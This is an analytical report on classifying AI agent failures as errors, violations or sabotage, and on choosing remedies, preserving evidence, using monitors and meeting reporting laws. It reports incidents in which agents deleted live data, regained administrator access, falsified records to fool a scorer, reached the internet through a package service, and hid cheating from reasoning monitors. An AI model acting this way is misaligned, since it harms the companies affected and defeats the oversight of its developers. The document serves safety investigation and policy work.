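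These criticisms apply most strongly to claims about how often models scheme. A single case can still disprove a claim that a model always follows its rules, as long as the researchers didn't instruct it to break them. Some later work also avoids artificial scenarios. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their AI screener not to count behavior that users had elicited with adversarial prompts, or extended role-play about an AI "breaking free". The 2026 investigations reran real incidents with controlled changes, much as Summerfield and colleagues recommend.

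Attributing intentions remains difficult even with good data. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers can reasonably guess an animal's basic drives, such as feeding and fleeing, but often don't know a language model's goals or beliefs. The best evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts a stated belief, but a chatbot only produces words. Agents are somewhat easier to assess because they also run commands. Reading a model's internal activity hasn't solved this problem. Gupta and colleagues found that two published deception detectors often raised false alarms on honest text, for example when a model was openly sarcastic or recited a deceptive line as an actor would.

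Summerfield and colleagues make a similar comparison with actors, noting that playing a gangster reveals little about what an actor wants offstage. That is a good reason not to assume that the underlying model has a gangster's desires. It is less reassuring when an agent destroys data in a company's live database, because the data is lost whatever character the agent was playing. Developers need to predict the behavior of the character an agent usually plays at work, and they can study that without deciding whether anything lies behind the character.

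### Defining the kinds by what changes the behavior

The tests for distinguishing errors, violations and sabotage treated an agent's response to a change as evidence of what it knew or wanted. Developers could instead define each category by the response. A failure would count as an error if it stopped once the agent had the correct facts and instructions. It would count as a violation if it continued after that but stopped once the shortcut no longer brought a benefit. If it continued even then, particularly if the agent found new ways to cause the same harm, the developer would treat it as possible sabotage.

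Suppose four agents each delete live data in 20% of reruns. The developer first labels the database clearly, then also changes the task so that deleting the data no longer helps.

| Share of reruns with a deletion | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Database clearly labeled as live | 1% | 19% | 10% | 19% |
| Clearly labeled, and deletion no longer helps | 1% | 1% | 1% | 18% |
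| Classification | Error | Violation | About half each | Possible sabotage |

Agent C shows an advantage of this approach. Reason's questions require yes-or-no answers, but a rate can show that two remedies would each remove part of the problem.

Safety science already has a classification that avoids intentions. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) explains that Hollnagel sorted errors by how an action visibly departs from a plan, such as by coming too early, repeating a step or leaving one out, while Reason sorted them by their mental causes. Visible departures are easier to agree on, but all four agents would fall into the same class because they all did the same thing. How the agents respond to changes is also observable, and it indicates which remedy is likely to work.

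Two recent studies support the approach. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) had four models decide whether to go ahead with a deployment. In every case that the researchers had labeled "rationalization" (13 to 44 per model), the model switched to halting the deployment after a targeted change to the scenario. The reasons the models gave were less reliable evidence of what drove their decisions. They sometimes left out factors that changed the decisions and stressed others that had little effect.

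In the second study, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model instructed to respond with "NO other text" did not mention a missing file. This could look like concealment, but the instruction appears to explain it, since the model reported the missing file once the researchers removed that line. The researchers also trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own behavior, and this skill carried over to new settings. Training models to explain their behavior gave mixed results.

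The definition works only if the investigator knows what each edit changed, and Aditya and Gerson ask how anyone can know this. If the clear label made the situation look staged, a saboteur might hold back and behave like Agent A, and the developer would classify the failure as an error. The classification therefore holds only for conditions like those tested, and needs rechecking when the agent gets new tools or less supervision.

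### When one remedy does several jobs

An employer can teach a worker a fact or threaten a penalty, and the two work differently. Retraining a model does both through the same process. If training rewards an agent for checking a database's address, it is hard to say whether the agent was taught something or given an incentive.

What the training should contain still depends on the diagnosis. An agent that misreads labels needs practice with confusing ones, while one that reads them correctly but ignores them needs tasks in which ignoring them isn't rewarded. Presentation also matters, because in inoculation prompting the same cheating solutions had different effects when the training prompt included a request for them. Many remedies, such as repairing a configuration file or removing access, involve no training.

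A bigger difference is that retraining a model changes every copy, whereas retraining one driver doesn't change the others. Misdiagnosing a model's error can therefore affect every customer. Suppose a model makes a million deletions a day and 100 of them are wrong. Training that prevents all 100 but makes the model refuse 1% of legitimate deletions would cause about 10,000 refusals a day.

The substitution test is easier to carry out with AI systems than with people. A manager has to imagine whether another competent worker would have done the same, while a developer can put a different model in the same situation. If that model fails too, the situation is probably the cause. The inference is weaker than with people, though, because models from different companies may have learned the same bad habit from similar training.

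"Just culture" policies are based on the assumption that blame discourages reporting. A similar problem can arise in AI whether or not the models fear blame, since penalties on written reasoning taught models to cheat without revealing it in that reasoning. For AI, the more specific lesson is to penalize the act but avoid penalizing its disclosure. The original lesson still applies to the developer's employees, since an engineer who expects blame for a misconfigured test has a reason to leave it unreported or to describe the result as the model's misbehavior.

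### Between mistake and violation

Reason's scheme classifies acts by whether a person knowingly broke a rule, but people can suspect that they are breaking one and carry on. The Model Penal Code, an influential 1962 template for American criminal law, covers such cases. It places two states of mind, recklessness and negligence, below purpose and knowledge. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person should have been aware of the risk but wasn't.

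In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court described willful blindness as believing that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Courts can treat it as equivalent to knowledge, so that people can't escape responsibility by choosing not to find out.

| State of mind | What the agent does before deleting the database | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Never considers that the database might be live | Mistake |
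| Recklessness | Sees a 30% chance that it is live and deletes it anyway | Between mistake and violation |
| Willful blindness | Thinks it is probably live and avoids the command that would confirm this | Violation |
| Knowledge | Confirms that it is live | Violation |

In the deployment study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved in a way that resembles recklessness. When the researchers raised the probability of harm, it mentioned the increase in 92% to 97% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. The comparison to recklessness is imperfect, because some of the risks may have been worth taking and because mentioning a risk doesn't prove that the model weighed it.

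Recklessness and willful blindness suggest different remedies. A reckless agent already recognizes the risk, so pointing it out again would achieve little. It needs a stricter limit on the risks it may take, or a training score that penalizes careless gambles. A developer can discourage willful blindness by requiring the agent to run the check it has been avoiding.

A self-serving belief is harder to classify. Mythos 5 explained away evidence that it was on the real internet rather than avoiding it. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who is aware that a fact is highly probable is treated as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false. A sincere but biased belief could therefore excuse someone who would otherwise be treated as knowing the fact.

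With an AI system, a developer can measure how much convenience biases its beliefs without judging whether it is sincere. The developer could give two copies of a model the same evidence about whether a database is live, and tell one copy to stop work if it is live and the other to stop if it isn't. An unbiased model would give the same estimate in both cases. If the first copy put the chance that the database is live at 30% and the second put it at 80%, the gap would measure the bias, and the developer could check whether training reduced it.

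## What should be done when the kind cannot be settled?

Some failures remain ambiguous even after thorough investigation. Anthropic reran Mythos 5's attack under many conditions, and the result still fell somewhere between a mistake and a violation. A company that has only a transcript will usually know less. It still has to do something about the agent, and it can choose a remedy by weighing how likely each kind of failure is and how bad the consequences of each remedy would be if the guess were wrong.

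### An illustrative decision

Suppose an agent has deleted a live database. The developer thinks there is a 70% chance that this was an error, a 27% chance of a violation and a 3% chance of sabotage. The developer can clarify the task, change the agent's incentives or impose adversarial controls. The table shows the loss that would result in each case, including any loss caused by the remedy itself. The numbers are illustrative, and the units are arbitrary.

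| Remedy | Loss if error (70%) | Loss if violation (27%) | Loss if sabotage (3%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify the task | 2 | 20 | 500 | 21.8 |
| Change incentives | 5 | 5 | 500 | 19.85 |
| Adversarial controls | 30 | 25 | 50 | 29.25 |

The expected loss is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability. For changing incentives, it is

(0.70 × 5) + (0.27 × 5) + (0.03 × 500) = 3.5 + 1.35 + 15 = 19.85

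Changing incentives is the best choice, even though the deletion was most likely an error. Clarifying the task would save 3 units if the deletion was an error but lose 15 more if it was a violation. Sabotage, though unlikely, accounts for 15 of the 19.85 units.

A small change in the probability of sabotage can therefore change the decision. If the probability of a violation stays at 27% and the probability of sabotage is s, the expected loss is 5 + 495s for changing incentives and 28.65 + 20s for adversarial controls. These are equal when s is about 0.05, so the controls become the best choice above that probability.

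Now suppose investigators find a gap in the agent's activity log. They judge that such a gap is twice as likely after sabotage as after an error or a violation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

(0.03 × 2) ÷ (0.03 × 2 + 0.97 × 1) = 0.06 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 0.058

The probability of sabotage rises from 3% to about 5.8%. Adversarial controls now have a lower expected loss than changing incentives (29.9 against 33.8), so the developer should switch to them, even though there is still a 94% chance that the agent meant no harm.

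Another clue of the same strength would raise the probability to 11%, but only if it were independent of the log. If a monitor raised an alarm because of the same gap, counting both would overstate the evidence against the agent.

### How far invented numbers can guide anyone

The 5% threshold depends heavily on the loss from unguarded sabotage. If that loss were 100 instead of 500, adversarial controls would be the best choice only if sabotage were at least about 32% likely. If it were 5,000, a probability of 0.5% would be enough. Few developers could say which of these losses is closest to the real one, because it depends on what the agent would do next.

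The probabilities are just as uncertain, because developers have seen too little sabotage outside artificial tests to calculate a figure like 3%. The strength of the evidence is also a matter of judgment. In the example, the log gap has to be about 1.7 times as likely under sabotage to change the decision. Investigators who estimated the ratio at 1.5 would keep the incentives remedy, and nobody could prove them wrong.

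The calculation is more useful for finding out which estimates matter. Doubling the loss from clarifying the task after an error, from 2 to 4, does not change the best choice. Raising the loss from unguarded sabotage from 500 to a little over 813 makes adversarial controls the best choice at the original 3%. People who disagree about the remedy can therefore discuss how much damage the agent could do instead of arguing about whether it was confused.

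It also puts a price on investigation. If the developer could learn the kind of failure for certain before choosing, it would always pick the right remedy, and its expected loss would be

(0.70 × 2) + (0.27 × 5) + (0.03 × 50) = 4.25

That is 15.6 units less than for the best choice made without the information. An investigation that settled the question would be worth doing if it used up no more than 15.6 units, including any harm done while it was under way. Real tests only shift the probabilities, so they are worth less.

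The example also simplifies the choice by allowing only one remedy. In practice, a developer can clarify the instructions and fix the incentives together, or impose strict controls for a week while investigators rerun the incident. Temporary controls are less burdensome than permanent ones, so they are easier to justify on weak evidence.

### Measures that help against every kind

Suppose the developer could also delay every deletion so that staff could restore the data, with losses of 6 for an error, 10 for a violation and 150 for sabotage. Delaying deletions is slightly worse than changing incentives in the two more likely cases, but its expected loss is only 11.4. With violations still at 27%, it is the best of the four options whenever the probability of sabotage is between about 0.6% and 17%, so the developer would no longer need to know whether that probability was 3% or 6%.

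Those losses are also invented, so the case for such measures has to come from real incidents. Restricted access is the strongest candidate, because an agent that can't reach live data can't delete it, whether by accident, as a shortcut or on purpose. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about isolation after the Claude incidents.

The restriction must also cover indirect routes, like the package service that let OpenAI's agents get online. Closing such routes is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security requirements. In August, a significant number of the company's workloads had not yet moved to environments that met those requirements.

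Making actions reversible is less burdensome. At PocketOS, a waiting period before the deletion became final would have given staff time to step in, whether the agent had been confused or careless. But nobody can reverse a leak. When Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's email addresses, there was nothing to restore. A patient saboteur might also wait until the recovery period had passed.

Making tasks solvable prevents many errors and violations. It does little to stop a saboteur, who doesn't need an impossible task as a reason to act, but it can make sabotage easier to find. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 incidents in the proportions of the example, with 970 errors and violations and 30 acts of sabotage. If repairing the tasks prevents 80% of the errors and violations, 194 of them remain. Investigators then have 224 incidents to examine instead of 1,000, and sabotage accounts for 13%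 of them instead of 3%.

### Preserving evidence before repairing anything

Developers should copy the evidence before they repair or retrain anything. For example, when OpenAI removed files that its agents had been storing in an outside organization's public account, it kept copies. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials in those copies and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, this raised the possibility that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Staff would have lost that link if they had deleted the files without copying them.

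The copies of the evidence have to be kept out of the agents' reach, because agents can use evidence left in place to repeat a breach. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material left over from the earlier attack in a shared store that anyone on the network could read, and they used it to regain administrator access.

The model that misbehaved is also evidence. Anthropic could revise its diagnosis of the Claude incidents because it could rerun the models that had caused them. A developer who retrains its only copy loses that option, and if the new version behaves well, nobody can tell which change was responsible. OpenAI moved the saved versions of its research model into restricted storage, which protects the evidence. But preserving a model is only useful if somebody can study it, and the outside investigators could not question this one.

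Records are also useful when the kind of failure never becomes clear. In July 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for long-running sessions that pauses the work and alerts the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. To test the monitor, the company replayed situations in which a model had misbehaved. A developer can do this without knowing why the model misbehaved, since the test only checks whether the new safeguard catches the misbehavior.

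Some remedies destroy evidence. Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning is the clearest case, because the model may keep cheating and stop mentioning it. In the example, that would make the log and the reasoning less informative the next time, and the developer would have to rely more on guesswork. If harm is still going on, stopping it has to come before carefully copying the evidence, but retraining can usually wait until the copying is done.

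### Responding to severity or to intent

Developers can often tell what an agent did even when they can't tell why. OpenAI's monitoring since the Hugging Face incident relies on this, looking for signs such as unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false ...".

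The teams don't have to decide what the agent intended, because an agent that crossed a boundary by mistake has still crossed it. The alert is real and the pause goes ahead. Expected loss also supports this rule. If a pause causes a loss of 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 500, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of the larger loss is above 0.2%. Requiring the teams to show first that sabotage was likely would be far too demanding for such a minor and reversible step.

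The rule might have changed the response to the June 27 alert, after which OpenAI's staff let the test continue. They had found an explanation for the activity, but under the new rule that would not have been enough, because the activity was real. It is less certain that the alert would have been severe enough to page anyone. OpenAI was still developing its severity levels when it published its technical report, but it said they would cover attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents.

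The protocol has weaknesses. Staff could dismiss an alert as a false positive because the model was only confused, which would bring intent back into the decision. Frequent false alarms could also make them quicker to dismiss a real one, and OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate when it announced the protocol. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. A pause also has to take effect quickly, and the company is working on tools to halt evaluations faster and end them automatically if nobody answers a page.

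Severity is an imperfect trigger if it means only the harm that occurred, since a failed attempt at sabotage may do no damage. OpenAI's planned triggers include attempts, which avoids part of this problem. A developer can also ask what the agent could have done with the access it had gained.

Intent is a poor trigger for an emergency response because it takes so long to establish. Anthropic's detailed reassessment of the Claude incidents came 41 days after its first diagnosis. If Anthropic had waited to learn the models' motives before isolating its tests, similar incidents could have occurred in the meantime. Motive matters more when the developer chooses a lasting remedy. A pause does not correct an ambiguous instruction or a reward for cheating, so the failure is likely to return when work resumes.

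### What the law requires developers to report

Legislators face a similar choice when they decide which incidents companies must report. California's SB 53 defines these incidents mainly by harm but also includes some deception. The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in regulated products, define them by harm alone.

| Rule | What makes an incident reportable | Does deception matter? | Deadline |
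|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, three categories | Death or injury after a model's parameters are stolen or altered, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk | No | 15 days |
| SB 53, remaining category | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes | 15 days |
| EU, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | No | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on severity |

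The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. If a reportable incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

A model's behavior can fall into the deception category even if the model did not wish to cause harm. Subverting monitoring to hide a shortcut could qualify, so the law can cover concealed violations as well as sabotage. But the deception must also increase catastrophic risk, and behavior in a test designed to elicit it is excluded. Data loss alone would not make any of the four versions of the deleted-database case reportable unless the damage was enormous.

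Because of the same gap, the law did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the Hugging Face incident, an attack on another company. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries. Evidence that the agents had falsified records came out later, but it might not have changed the official's conclusion, because the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer.

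OpenAI, which originally opposed the law, has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also concludes that the state needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The report notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so the choice of categories matters beyond California. One improvement would be to make unauthorized access to outsiders' systems reportable whatever the model's motive. Companies could usually establish within 15 days whether such access had occurred, but Anthropic's experience suggests that they often couldn't determine that quickly whether a model had been deceptive.

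The European approach avoids that question, but harm can also be hard to judge. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, points out that many terms in the law's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined. Two companies could disagree about whether a lost database counts as "serious harm to property". A rule based only on harm would also miss a sabotage attempt that the developer stopped in time.

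Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, a company investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. Retraining the model could easily affect that evaluation. The company can send an incomplete report first and complete it later, so it doesn't have to settle on a cause to meet the deadline. These rules will take time to arrive because, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments in July postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

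General-purpose models come under separate rules. The EU's code of practice for the most capable of them sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Companies that sign the code also agree to describe the chain of events and analyze the root cause. They send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days. Severity therefore determines how quickly a company must report an incident, and the company still has time to find out what kind of failure it was.

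California requires much less. Its reporting form must cover the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to explain the cause. An official with only the required information could not tell whether the developer had clarified an instruction when it should have changed a reward.
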